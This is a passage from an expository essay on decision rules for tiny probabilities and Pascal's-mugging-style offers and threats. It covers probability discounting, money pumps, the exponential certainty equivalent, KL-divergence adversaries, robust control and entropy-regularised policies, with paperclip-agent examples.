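We can arrange the prospects so that B pays 100 dollars in one state where A pays 10, and they pay the same in every other state, which makes B plainly better. Outcome discounting ignores the 100-dollar prizes and rescales the rest, so A is worth 0.50/0.99 × 10, or about 5.05 dollars, and B is worth exactly 5. Because these values differ, the tie-breaker doesn't apply, and the rule ranks A above B. Tail discounting values both at about 5.11 dollars, and the tie-breaker correctly ranks B above A.

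State discounting can also get this case right, but it has trouble with three options. In another of Kosonen's examples, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and t is 0.02:

| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When the agent compares A with B, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with probability 0.02, so the agent counts that state and prefers A. When it compares B with C, number 1 is a separate state with probability 0.01, so the agent ignores that state and prefers B. When it compares C with A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states because C pays a different amount in each. The agent ignores both and prefers C, which pays a dollar where A pays nothing. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

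The agent could instead consider all three options together when dividing the states. It would then ignore numbers 1 and 2 and choose B, but it would switch to A if C became unavailable. It could also compare each option separately with doing nothing, but this brings back the mistake about the 100-dollar prizes.

Monton replies that ordinary expected-utility theory has a similar fault, since it ignores a better result in a state that is possible but has zero probability, such as a dart landing on one exact point. This is a weak defence of outcome discounting, which ignores better results even in states with positive probability.

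### Cibinel's dilemma

Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) starts from gambles like Pruss's, which consist entirely of unlikely outcomes that an agent shouldn't ignore. A discounter needs a procedure for deciding which unlikely outcomes to count, and Cibinel argues that any such procedure leads to either fanatical verdicts or cyclic preferences.

The standard offer illustrates the first problem. Suppose an agent uses tail discounting with t = 10^-9 and has a 10^-9 chance, unrelated to the stranger, of receiving 10^20 units. This chance fills the upper tail. The stranger's 10^15 units are a worse outcome, so they fall just below the tail and the agent counts them. They add 10^-10 × 10^15 = 100,000 units to the expectation, so the agent pays. Kosonen makes the same point about people who give heaven a non-negligible probability.

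The agent could avoid this by comparing two options state by state and ignoring large differences that are sufficiently unlikely. It would then refuse the stranger, but its preferences among A, B and C in the table would again form a cycle. Cibinel also argues that letting the threshold vary with context brings back one problem or the other.

### Paying to lose an option

Tail discounting also conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, because mixing a gamble with something else can push the probability of its bad outcomes below the threshold. Kosonen uses this to construct a money pump, a series of trades in which the agent loses money and gains nothing.

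Let t be 0.01. The agent will receive 1 dollar with probability 0.98. Otherwise she faces a gamble with an even chance of gaining 1 dollar or losing a million. Overall, she has a 99% chance of gaining a dollar and a 1% chance of losing a million. Tail discounting removes the loss and values the package at 1 dollar.

A dealer now tells her that if the gamble comes up, he will let her cancel it for free. She knows she would cancel, since the gamble would then carry a 50% chance of losing a million dollars. If she would cancel, the package has a 98% chance of a dollar and a 2% chance of nothing, which is worth 0.97/0.98, or about 99 cents, under tail discounting. She is therefore willing to pay the dealer almost a cent to withdraw his offer. But the offer would have protected her from losing a million dollars, and she could have kept the original package for free by declining to cancel.

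She can keep her money by making a plan at the start and sticking to it, a policy called resolute choice. But her plan would be to accept the gamble if it comes up, however much she could lose. Kosonen considers this unreasonable even for someone who values keeping to plans. A discounter might answer that this complaint just repeats the objection to preferring the original package. The example is still damaging, because it has only three possible payoffs and a real dealer could set it up. Lin could also be made to pay to avoid an offer, but her case required a St Petersburg game.

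Some philosophers would replace the threshold with knowledge, so that an agent ignores whatever she knows won't happen. Kosonen shows that this can lead to the same problem. Suppose ticket A wins a fortune if all seven lottery numbers are right, and ticket B wins a modest prize if at least five are. A woman holding B knows that A will lose but doesn't know that B will. If she learns that she has five numbers right, she will no longer know that A will lose, so she would swap B for A. Until then, she considers A worthless, so she will pay to make sure that nobody offers her the swap.

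### Small risks that add up

Yoaav Isaacs criticised Smith's view in a 2016 article, *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected*. According to Kosonen, his objection concerns choices made over time. Suppose a paperclip agent with a threshold of 10^-9 has a button that makes one paperclip but has a 5 × 10^-10 chance of destroying all its factories. The agent presses the button because the danger falls below its threshold. If it does this ten billion times, it has about a 99.3% chance of losing the factories.

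Smith and Monton reply that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The total risk from ten billion presses is far above the threshold, so the agent shouldn't adopt a policy of pressing. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies the same reasoning to seat belts. The risk of dying on a single journey is tiny, but the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, and wearing a seat belt is a policy for reducing it.

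This is a reasonable answer for one agent repeating one action, but it is often unclear which risks to consider together. If an unhealthy diet brings a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million independent diseases, someone who considers them separately might ignore them all, even though her chance of getting at least one is about 63%.

The risks can also fall on different people. In Kosonen's example, someone fires a gun into the air at a celebration and gives everyone a few seconds of excitement. Suppose the falling bullet is certain to hit one person in a crowd of 20,000. By Buffon's threshold, each person can ignore a risk of 1 in 20,000, so each is better off with the shot. Someone who considers the crowd as a whole should still object, because the bullet will hit one of them. Discounters must therefore accept that an action can be better for everyone individually but worse overall.

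The reverse happens when many people can help. Suppose an asteroid is approaching, and each of many defence systems has a negligible chance of stopping it. If each operator ignores that chance, nobody fires, although firing all the systems would almost certainly stop the asteroid. Kosonen points out that if the operators solve this by thinking as a group, whether an operator should fire depends on how many others exist, even if their chances of success are independent of hers. This violates Separability, and Russell's argument against Separability doesn't justify the violation because it used correlated events.

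### Choosing the threshold

Any threshold leaves some fanatical choices in place. As Beckstead and Thomas note, an agent with unbounded utility and Monton's threshold still prefers a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough prize to any sure good. The agent is also timid at the threshold. Making the threshold vague blurs this boundary. Letting each person choose a threshold may be acceptable for private gambles, but Kosonen doubts that a personal choice can settle which prospects are ethically better.

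Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a reason for a threshold that doesn't depend on the stakes. Our evidence is often too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and we may then have good reason to round down to zero. This can justify ignoring an outcome whose probability we guess to be 10^-20, but not one whose probability of 10^-20 follows from the rules of a lottery. Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* replaces the probability threshold with normic risk, which depends on how abnormal an event would be.

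#### Sotala's lifetime of choices

In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, Kaj Sotala derives a threshold from the number of choices an agent makes. Like Monton, he trusts expected utility only for gambles an agent can repeat often enough. He therefore suggests ignoring a probability if the agent wouldn't expect the event to happen even once in all the similar deals it could make in its lifetime. Someone who accepted a deal with a 10^-21 chance of success every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals and have about two chances in a trillion of ever winning.

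In his worked example, an agent has 1,000 units of time and three possible actions:

- A takes 1 unit of time, pays off with probability 1/3 and has an expected utility of 2.
- B takes 3 units, pays off with probability 10^-14 and has an astronomically large expected utility.
- C takes 5 units, pays off with probability 1/100 and has an expected utility of 20.

Always choosing A gives about 333 successes and a total utility of 2,000. Always choosing C gives two successes and a total of 4,000. Always choosing B gives about 3 × 10^-12 expected successes, so the agent counts B's utility as zero and chooses C.

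Sotala admits that requiring one expected success is arbitrary and probably too strict, since it implies that people shouldn't wear seat belts. He would let the required number depend on the agent's attitude to risk, but doesn't know how to choose it. One commenter points out that, under this rule, someone who lives for 80 years would ignore a catastrophe that happens every 80.01 years but devote her life to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years. Another notes that if the catastrophe is bad enough, a gradual cutoff still leads to an abrupt change in behavior, just at a different point.

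The rule also protects artificial agents less than people. A program that makes a thousand comparable decisions a second makes ten billion in about 116 days. If each deal has a 10^-10 probability of success, the expected number of successes over that period is one, so the program could no longer ignore the standard offer.

#### Razdan's probability of failure

*Bounding the Long Tail* (2026), a preprint by Vipul Razdan, proposes a threshold for AI agents based on their own reliability. There is always some chance that a physical agent's reasoning or perception has failed badly, whether through faulty hardware, corrupted software or deception. Engineers could estimate this chance from error rates, and for a well-designed system it might be 10^-10 or less. Razdan says the agent should ignore any hypothesis less probable than this, and that designers may set the threshold higher for safety.

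He argues that no evidence could make such a hypothesis worth considering, because whatever seems to support it is more likely to result from a malfunction. He compares the threshold to the event horizon of a black hole, because a hypothesis that falls below it can never rise back above it.

We can test this with Bayes' rule. Let H be the unlikely hypothesis, F the hypothesis that the agent's reasoning has failed, and E the evidence. Then

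P(H given E)/P(F given E) = P(H)/P(F) × P(E given H)/P(E given F).

The first ratio on the right is less than 1, but the second can be very large. Suppose a machine draws a random 12-digit number, so each number has a prior probability of 10^-12, and the agent's probability of failure is 10^-10. If the agent is working properly, it almost certainly reads the number that came up. If its failure makes it see a random number, it has only a 10^-12 chance of seeing that one. The second ratio is then about 10^12, and the hypothesis that this number came up is about ten billion times more probable than failure. An agent that had excluded every hypothesis with a prior probability below 10^-10 couldn't learn the result of the draw.

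Razdan is right about a narrower class of cases. In this example, H starts out 100 times less probable than F, so the evidence can't make H more probable than F if a failure would produce that evidence at least a hundredth as often as H would. A deceiver can meet that condition by imitating exactly what an honest benefactor would do, but independent checks make imitation harder. If a failing agent would pass each check with probability 1/10 and H guarantees a pass, H becomes more probable than F after three passed checks. Razdan accepts that further checks can make smaller probabilities worth considering, since he says that a committee of independent agents could safely use a lower threshold.

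Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, reject a similar shortcut in the history of science, where leaving out implausible theories can seriously distort the results. The fact that failure remains more probable than H isn't enough reason to ignore H. One of Sotala's commenters observes that someone who is undetectably insane can't predict which choices would be good. If failure gives the agent no reason to prefer paying or refusing, the choice can still depend on H.

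### A threshold of one in a billion

An agent with a threshold of 10^-9 and no unrelated chance of a comparable prize refuses the standard offer under all three versions of the rule, and would still refuse if the stranger promised 3↑↑↑3 units. It also ignores the standard threat, which has the same probability.

But the agent still gives the stranger a 10^-10 chance of being honest and updates that chance on new evidence. Suppose he performs a trick that is eleven times more likely if he is honest than if he is not. The probability that he is honest rises to about 1.1 × 10^-9. Under outcome discounting, the offer's value jumps from zero to about 1.1 million units. Tail discounting removes 10^-9 of the probability and leaves 10^-10, so the offer is worth about 100,000 units. The agent pays the 5 units in either case.

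Under tail discounting, a probability of just over 1.000005 × 10^-9 would be enough for this prize, and with a larger prize the probability could be even closer to the threshold. Raising the threshold to 10^-6 would require the stranger to produce evidence about 10,000 times more likely if he is honest than if he is not. But the agent would also ignore a one-in-two-million chance of a real catastrophe.

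The stranger might not need a trick if the agent accepts Smith and Monton's reply to Isaacs. Suppose the agent expects 200 independent demands like the standard offer. Their combined chance of success is about 2 × 10^-8, twenty times the threshold. If the agent evaluates them as a single policy, it pays all 200, for a total of 1,000 units. To refuse the muggers and still leave the factory button alone, the agent would have to treat ten billion presses as one decision and 200 demands as separate ones.

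## The exponential certainty equivalent

An agent that ignores small probabilities has to decide which of its choices to consider together, because risks that are negligible one at a time may add up. Another rule avoids this difficulty when the gambles are independent. Let v be the value of an outcome, and let θ be a positive number that sets how cautious the agent is. The rule values a prospect at

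C = −(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θv)]

where E is the average over the agent's own probabilities. The agent chooses the option with the highest C.

Suppose θ is 0.01 and a fair coin toss yields either 100 units or nothing. The quantity e^(−θv) is about 0.368 for 100 units and 1 for nothing, so its average is about 0.684. C is then −100 × ln 0.684, or about 38. The agent is indifferent between the coin toss and a guaranteed payoff of about 38 units, although the toss has an expected value of 50.

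C is the certainty equivalent of an agent that maximises expected utility with the utility function −e^(−θv). This function differs from the exponential curve K(1 − e^(−v/K)) with K = 1/θ only in its zero and unit, so the two rank prospects alike. For prospects with finitely many outcomes, the agent satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and a dealer cannot exploit it as he can exploit an agent that ignores small probabilities. Its utility stays below zero however much it gains, but is unbounded below if its losses are unbounded.

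### KL divergence and exponential tilting

A second form of the rule shows what the agent is guarding against. It uses KL divergence, or relative entropy, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If P gives the outcomes probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and Q gives them q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, then

KL(Q‖P) = q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + q₂ ln(q₂/p₂) + q₃ ln(q₃/p₃) + …

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads three times in four, KL(Q‖P) is about 0.131. The order matters, since KL(P‖Q) is about 0.144. If Q gives a positive probability to an outcome that has probability zero under P, KL(Q‖P) is infinite.

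Exponential tilting shifts probability in P from good outcomes to bad ones. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(−θv), then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add to 1. In the coin toss for 100 units, tilting lowers the probability of the prize from 0.5 to about 0.269.

### An adversary who pays to change the odds

The second form of the rule is

C = the minimum over all distributions Q of E_Q[v] + (1/θ) KL(Q‖P)

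where E_Q[v] is the expected value under Q. Imagine that the agent chooses a prospect and an adversary then chooses the probabilities. He wants the agent's expected value to be low, but he pays 1/θ units for every unit of KL divergence between his distribution and the agent's. In Strzalecki (2011), *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, the adversary is "Nature", and the payments keep her from straying far from the agent's best guess.

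To derive this form, let Z stand for E[e^(−θv)] and let Q* be the tilted distribution, which gives outcome i the probability pᵢ e^(−θvᵢ)/Z. For any other distribution Q,

ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) = ln(qᵢ/q*ᵢ) + ln(q*ᵢ/pᵢ) = ln(qᵢ/q*ᵢ) − θvᵢ − ln Z.

Averaging both sides over Q gives

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q*) − θE_Q[v] − ln Z.

Dividing by θ and rearranging gives

E_Q[v] + (1/θ) KL(Q‖P) = −(1/θ) ln Z + (1/θ) KL(Q‖Q*).

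The first term on the right is C. The second is zero if Q is the tilted distribution and positive otherwise, so the adversary chooses the tilted distribution, and the minimum is C.

In the coin toss, he lowers the chance of the prize to 0.269 and the expected value to 26.9. The change has a KL divergence of 0.111, which adds a penalty of 11.1 units and brings the total to 38, as before. He could also leave the odds unchanged and incur no penalty, so C is never higher than the prospect's expected value.

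### Promises

With θ at 0.01, the St Petersburg game is worth about 7.0. The adversary incurs only a small penalty for making the game's expected payoff finite. Tilting the probabilities reduces the chance of winning more than 1,000 units from 1 in 512 to about 4 in 100 million, while the chance of winning only 2 units rises just from 50% to 53%. The expected payoff becomes 5.7, and adding the penalty of 1.3 gives the value of 7.0.

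In the standard offer, the adversary can make the prize impossible by moving its 10^-10 probability to other outcomes, for a penalty of about 10^-8 units. The chance of the prize is worth at most about 10^-8 to the agent, so the agent refuses to pay 5 for it. A larger prize makes no difference, because a small chance p of any prize is worth at most about p/θ.

This protection makes the agent very cautious even when probabilities are not tiny. If θ is 0.01, the agent will not give up 5 units for a prize of any size unless the chance of winning is at least 4.9%. An even chance of saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69 lives saved for certain. A smaller θ makes the agent less cautious, but once θ falls below 2 × 10^-11, the agent accepts the standard offer.

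### Threats

The same rule greatly exaggerates unlikely losses. Suppose an agent with θ at 0.01 faces a 10^-10 chance of losing 3,000 units. Its expected loss is 3 × 10^-7, but

C = −100 × ln(1 − 10^-10 + 10^-10 × e^30),

which is about −697.5. The agent would give up 697 units to remove a risk that costs it less than a millionth of a unit on average.

This happens because the adversary's penalty for making a loss nearly certain depends on the loss's original probability, not its size. Raising a 10^-10 chance to near certainty takes a KL divergence of about ln(10^10), or 23, which carries a penalty of about 2,303 units. Once the loss is much greater than 2,303 units, the adversary makes it nearly certain, and every further unit of loss lowers C by one unit.

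| Units at stake, with a probability of 10^-10 | Expected gain or loss | Value of the chance to win them | Cost of the chance to lose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^-7 | 10^-8 | 0.0002 |
| 2,000 | 2 × 10^-7 | 10^-8 | 4.7 |
| 3,000 | 3 × 10^-7 | 10^-8 | 697.5 |
| 10,000 | 10^-6 | 10^-8 | 7,697 |
| 10^15 | 100,000 | 10^-8 | 10^15 − 2,303 |

The last row includes the standard threat. An agent that maximises expected value would pay up to 100,000 units to escape it, while one that maximises C would pay nearly the whole 10^15. At the same odds, a mugger could get 5 units from the second agent by threatening a loss of just 2,006. No positive θ solves the problem, because C never exceeds the expected value, so the agent would always pay at least 100,000 units to escape the standard threat.

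Threats and offers swap roles if θ is negative. The formula becomes (1/|θ|) ln E[e^(|θ|v)], and the adversary becomes an ally who incurs a penalty for improving the odds. With θ at −0.01, the agent ignores the standard threat, which lowers its certainty equivalent by only 10^-8 units, but it values the prize in the standard offer at 10^15 − 2,303 units and the St Petersburg game at infinity.

### Losses with heavy tails

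If losses have a heavy tail, C is minus infinity for every positive θ. Consider a gamble that loses 2^k units with probability 1/4^k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and otherwise loses nothing. Its expected loss is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. But the terms of E[e^(−θv)] are e^(θ × 2^k)/4^k, which grow without limit, so the expectation is infinite and C is minus infinity. C is also minus infinity for an agent that assigns even a 10^-100 probability to facing this gamble.

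With θ at 0.01, the adversary pays about 139 × k units to make the loss of 2^k certain. He pays 1,386 units to take away only 1,024 when k is 10, but 1,525 to take away 2,048 when k is 11. Each further increase of 1 in k doubles the loss but adds only about 139 units to the payment, so he can push the total as low as he likes.

Losses with lighter tails can also make C minus infinity. If a loss follows an exponential distribution with mean m, then C is (1/θ) ln(1 − θm). With θ at 0.01, a mean loss of 50 gives a C of about −69, and a mean loss of 100 gives minus infinity. For a normally distributed payoff, C is finite for every θ and equals the mean minus θ/2 times the variance.

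Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, found the same problem in a related method used in finance and insurance, which calculates the worst expected loss among all models within a fixed KL divergence of a reference model. If the reference model's losses have a heavier tail than an exponential distribution, some of these models have an infinite expected loss, however small the permitted divergence. This happens with the log-normal distribution, a common choice for such losses. Analysts can cut off the reference model's tail, but Kruse and colleagues point out that the cutoff is always somewhat arbitrary.

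An agent with a universal prior cannot choose where the prior's tail ends. If the agent's value is computably unbounded from below, so is −e^(−θv), and by de Blanc's theorem C is minus infinity for every policy. But if value has a floor, C is finite under any prior that gives finite outcomes a positive probability. If an agent's value is the total number of paperclips in existence, for example, the floor is zero. Such an agent can still overreact to threats against what it already has, like the agent that would give up nearly all of its 10^15 paperclips to protect the rest.

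### Adding independent gambles

If X and Y are independent, the average of e^(−θ(X + Y)) is the average of e^(−θX) times the average of e^(−θY). The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so C(X + Y) = C(X) + C(Y). Two independent St Petersburg games are therefore worth about 14.0, and 200 independent chances of the standard prize are worth 200 times 10^-8. An agent that faces 200 muggers refuses them all, whether it decides on each one separately or chooses a single policy for all of them.

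The agent also won't press the factory button that makes one paperclip and has a 5 × 10^-10 chance of destroying all its factories. With θ at 0.01, even a single press is a bad choice if the factories would otherwise make more than about 1,700 paperclips, so the agent can reject the button without considering ten billion presses.

Additivity also explains why independent value in distant places does not affect the choices of an agent with an exponential curve. It adds the same amount to the C of every option, which leaves their ranking unchanged if that amount is finite.

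Additivity fails if the gambles are linked. Suppose three muggers each threaten a loss of 1,000 units, and the threats are either all genuine, with probability 10^-10, or all empty. The agent treats each threat on its own as equivalent to a sure loss of about 0.0002 units, but it treats the three together, a 10^-10 chance of losing 3,000, as equivalent to a sure loss of 697.5. Muggers who all claim the same magic powers are linked in this way, so the agent still has to consider their threats together. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* proves that the ordinary expectation is the only rule that respects stochastic dominance and adds across all gambles, linked or not.

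#### Why no additive rule handles both promises and threats

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, worked out which other rules are additive. They looked for every way of assigning a number to a gamble with bounded payoffs that satisfies three conditions:

- A guaranteed amount gets that amount as its number.
- A gamble that stochastically dominates another never gets a lower number.
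- The number for the sum of two independent gambles is the sum of their numbers.

They proved that the only such rules are exponential certainty equivalents and weighted averages of them. The averages can include certainty equivalents with positive and negative θ, the ordinary expectation (θ = 0), and a gamble's lowest and highest payoffs, which are the limits as θ goes to plus or minus infinity.

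Therefore, no rule of this kind can limit the effect of both promises and threats. Let w be the total weight a rule gives to values of θ at or below zero. For these values, the certainty equivalent is at least the expected value, so a chance p of winning U units is worth at least w × p × U. For positive values of θ, the certainty equivalent is at most the expected value, so a chance p of losing U units has a value of at most −(1 − w) × p × U. At least one of w and 1 − w is positive, so a mugger can always succeed by raising either his promise or his threat. An agent that wants protection from both has to give up additivity, as one with a mirrored utility curve does.

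Heavy tails narrow the choice of rule further. Mu and colleagues cite two earlier results. The first is that, among rules of this kind, only the expectation assigns a finite number to every gamble whose moments (the averages of its payoff, its payoff squared and so on) are all finite. The second is that no rule of this kind assigns a finite number to every gamble.

Additivity is useful in organisations whose members decide separately. Suppose several employees each choose between gambles, and each employee's gambles are independent of the others'. Their choices can combine into a total that is stochastically dominated by the total from some other set of choices. Mu and colleagues prove that the only way to prevent this is for all the employees to use the same additive rule. The same reasoning applies to a paperclip agent that runs many factories and lets each decide separately.

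#### The unit of value

The rule depends on the unit in which the agent measures value. If θ is 0.01 per dollar, the St Petersburg game is worth 7 dollars. Someone who switches to cents and keeps θ at 0.01 will value the same game at about 263 cents. To get the same answer as before, she has to divide θ by 100 when she switches.

Designers therefore have to choose an amount of value, 1/θ, at which caution becomes important. C is close to the expected value when all the possible payoffs are much smaller than 1/θ, but can be far below it when they are much larger. If 1/θ is 100, a coin toss that pays 100 units or nothing is worth 38, but one that pays 1,000 or nothing is worth only 69. The rule violates Wilkinson's Scale Independence, and a θ that suits a small workshop could make a worldwide manufacturer far too cautious.

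### Attitude to risk and distrust of probabilities

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility already reflects an agent's attitude to risk. If u is an agent's utility, the agent ranks prospects by E[u] and has no reason to calculate −(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θu)]. If an agent does rank them by the second formula, its utility is −e^(−θu), not u. This is a good objection to applying the rule to utilities, but it does not apply when v is a number of lives or paperclips, because such a number does not reflect an attitude to risk.

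Strzalecki describes another use of the formula that avoids counting risk twice. The agent first computes expected utility for gambles with known odds, then applies the exponential rule only to uncertainty for which it has no reliable probabilities. The curve −e^(−θu) here represents the agent's distrust of its own model of the world.

Daniel Ellsberg's urns illustrate the difference. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the urn with known proportions. Expected-utility theory cannot explain this, because anyone who is indifferent between the colours must give red a probability of 1/2 in both urns. Suppose winning has a utility of 100 and losing 0. If θ is 0.01 and the agent applies the exponential rule only to the second urn, a bet on the first is worth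 50 and a bet on the second 38.

A mugger's offer is more like the second urn, since nobody has measured how often such strangers tell the truth. An agent that distrusts its own estimate can refuse the standard offer even if its utility equals value. It will still pay 5 units for a lottery ticket with a known 10^-10 chance of 10^15 units, because it trusts those odds. Distrusting its estimates protects the agent from dubious promises, but the agent is still fanatical and is more easily swayed by dubious threats.

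### Robust control

Engineers used the formula before economists did. *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming* (2026) traces its use in operations research and control theory to work published in the early 1970s by Ronald Howard and James Matheson and by David Jacobson. An engineer who designs a controller has an approximate model of the machine and wants the controller to work even if the model is somewhat wrong. Designing for such errors is called robust control, and the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought it into macroeconomics. They applied the exponential certainty equivalent at every step of a plan, so that each evaluation of the future allows for errors in the model.

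In Hansen and Sargent's work, P is the model that the agent considers most plausible, and the penalty 1/θ on each unit of divergence measures the agent's trust in that model. They write θ for this penalty, so their θ is the inverse of the one used here. With complete trust, the penalty is infinite and the agent maximises expected utility. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) shows how several versions of the game against an adversary are related. For example, the adversary can face a penalty for each unit of divergence or a fixed limit on total divergence.

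Robust control is reasonable when the possible losses are limited. Suppose θ is 0.01 and a machine has a 10^-10 chance of causing its worst possible loss, 100 units. The rule values this risk at 1.7 times its expected loss, which is a modest safety margin. If the loss is 3,000 units at the same probability, the rule values the risk at over two billion times its expected loss.

A fixed budget of divergence has a similar effect. With a budget of 0.01, the adversary can raise a fair coin's chance of heads only to about 57%, but he can raise a 10^-10 chance of disaster to about 1 in 1,500, which multiplies the expected loss by nearly seven million. Doubt that seems small for ordinary events can therefore greatly increase the expected loss from very unlikely ones.

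#### Many small gambles

Unlikely events can also determine the agent's choices in a long series of moderate gambles. Suppose it can take a thousand independent fair coin tosses, each paying 100 units or nothing, and θ is 0.01. By additivity, the series is worth about 38,000 units to the agent, although under the original probabilities the total will almost certainly be close to 50,000. Under the adversary's distribution, each toss pays out only 27% of the time, and the chance that a fair coin does so badly in a thousand tosses is below 10^-48. The agent would sell the series for 40,000 units because of an event it considers almost impossible.

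In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025) find a similar pattern for an expected-utility maximiser who controls a randomly growing quantity, such as wealth, over a long period. The maximiser's best actions are generally responses to events that become less likely as the period gets longer. Cautious investors give up great wealth because of unrealistic fears of ruin, and bold ones make choices that will almost certainly disappoint them.

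### The free-energy formula

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun reached the same equation by studying bounded rationality, which concerns agents with limited time, memory and computing power. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), they start with the cost of moving from one state of information to a more specific one. They assume that this cost depends only on the probability p of the more specific state, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that less probable states cost more to reach. Only a multiple of −ln p satisfies all three assumptions, and the average cost of changing a whole distribution is then proportional to KL divergence.

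The agent begins with a distribution p₀ and changes it to a distribution p that maximises

E_p[U] − (1/β) KL(p‖p₀)

where U is the gain from each outcome and β is positive. The best p is proportional to p₀ × e^(βU), and the maximum is (1/β) ln E[e^(βU)], with the average taken over p₀. Replacing β with −θ and U with v gives the exponential certainty equivalent.

In *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, Gottwald and Braun (2020) explain that physicists introduced free energy in the nineteenth century to measure how much of a system's energy can do useful work. The term now covers many quantities that combine an average with a multiple of an entropy, including the one Ortega and Braun use.

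The formula means different things for actions and beliefs. If p describes the agent's own actions, a positive β measures how much effort it can put into finding good ones, and the KL term is a penalty on its policy. If p describes events outside its control, the agent is optimistic when β is positive and pessimistic when β is negative. It expects the best possible outcome as β goes to infinity, uses its original probabilities at zero, and expects the worst outcome as β goes to minus infinity. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) describes the pessimist's environment as an opponent with limited rationality. In the limit of minus infinity, the agent follows the minimax rule from game theory and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

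This derivation gives a reason for using KL divergence, but it also shows where the exaggerated threats come from. KL divergence depends on probabilities and not on what is at stake, so making a 10^-10 event certain takes the same 23 nats whether the event destroys one paperclip or 10^15. That is reasonable if the divergence measures the resources needed to process information, but much harder to defend if it measures how likely the agent's model is to be wrong.

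### Doubts about several models

An agent may consider several models of the world and distrust each one. In *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, Hashidate (2026) studies an agent with one KL penalty for changing the probabilities within a model and another for changing the weights on the models. He proves that the two penalties combine into a single KL penalty exactly when they are equal per unit of divergence.

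If both prices are 1/θ, the proof that they combine is short. Model i gives a prospect the value Cᵢ = −(1/θ) ln Eᵢ[e^(−θv)]. Applying the rule again to these values, with weight mᵢ on model i, gives

−(1/θ) ln(m₁e^(−θC₁) + m₂e^(−θC₂) + …) = −(1/θ) ln(m₁E₁[e^(−θv)] + m₂E₂[e^(−θv)] + …).

The right-hand side is the ordinary rule applied to the average of the models. An agent unsure whether a mugger is a liar or a wizard can therefore average the two models' probabilities first and calculate C once.

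Hashidate gives the example of an investor who weights two forecasts equally. One gives a boom a probability of 50%, a normal year 30% and a crash 20%, and the other swaps the probabilities of boom and crash. If the penalties for doubting a forecast and for doubting the weights are both 1, a claim that pays 1 unit in a boom is worth about 0.25 to her, whether she evaluates the forecasts separately or averages them. If the penalties are 1 and 3 respectively, no single penalty reproduces her choices. A single penalty would have to be 1 to match her value for a claim on a normal year, about which the forecasts agree, but 1.06 to match her value for the claim on a boom.

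If the agent uses KL divergence within each model, the two layers merge in every case only if the curve for combining the models is exponential. Within a large family of alternative divergences, only KL divergence leads to the exponential formula. These uniqueness theorems assume bounded utility, so they do not cover heavy-tailed losses. They also do not show that an agent should want the two layers to merge.

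The chi-squared divergence, one of the alternatives, shows what the agent could gain by giving up that property. It adds up (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ over the outcomes, so the adversary must pay much more to raise very small probabilities. If he pays 100 units for each unit of this divergence, then by Hashidate's formula a 10^-10 chance of losing 3,000 units lowers the agent's certainty equivalent by less than 3 × 10^-6 units, instead of 697.5. But he can still make any loss with that probability certain for about a trillion units, so the standard threat lowers the certainty equivalent by 99.9% of 10^15 units.

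## Entropy penalties on an agent's policy

Applied to an agent's own actions, Ortega and Braun's free-energy formula penalises changes in the agent's behaviour, not changes in the probabilities of events. Let π0 be a starting policy, which gives each available action a probability, and let π be the policy the agent adopts. The agent chooses π to maximise

E_π[U] − (1/β) KL(π‖π0)

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a and β is a positive number. As before, the solution reweights the starting probabilities exponentially:

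π(a) = π0(a) × e^(βU(a))/Z

where Z is the average of e^(βU) under π0. The solution exists only if Z is finite. If π0 gives n actions equal probabilities, the penalty is smallest when π is most random, because KL(π‖π0) equals ln n minus the entropy of π. Researchers therefore call such policies entropy-regularised. With two actions worth 0 and 1, equal starting odds and β = 1, the agent takes the better action 73% of the time. It comes closer to maximising as β grows, and closer to copying π0 as β shrinks.

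This agent calculates U(a) by averaging over outcomes in the ordinary way, and the penalty applies only afterwards, so the agent is not cautious about outcomes. It values a 50% chance of 100 units at 50, whereas the exponential rule with θ = 0.01 gives 38.

### Random choices and the mugger

In the standard offer, a 10^-10 chance of 10^15 units for a price of 5, paying has an expected utility of 99,995 and refusing has 0. With β = 1 and equal starting odds, the agent refuses with probability

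1/(1 + e^99,995), or about e^(−99,995),

which is less than 1 in 10^43,427. The standard threat gives the same figure, because paying is again better by 99,995 units.

A much smaller β makes the agent pay less reliably, but it also worsens its ordinary decisions. With β at 10^-5, the agent still pays the mugger 73% of the time, but when it can save 1,000 lives without giving anything up, it does so only 50.25% of the time.

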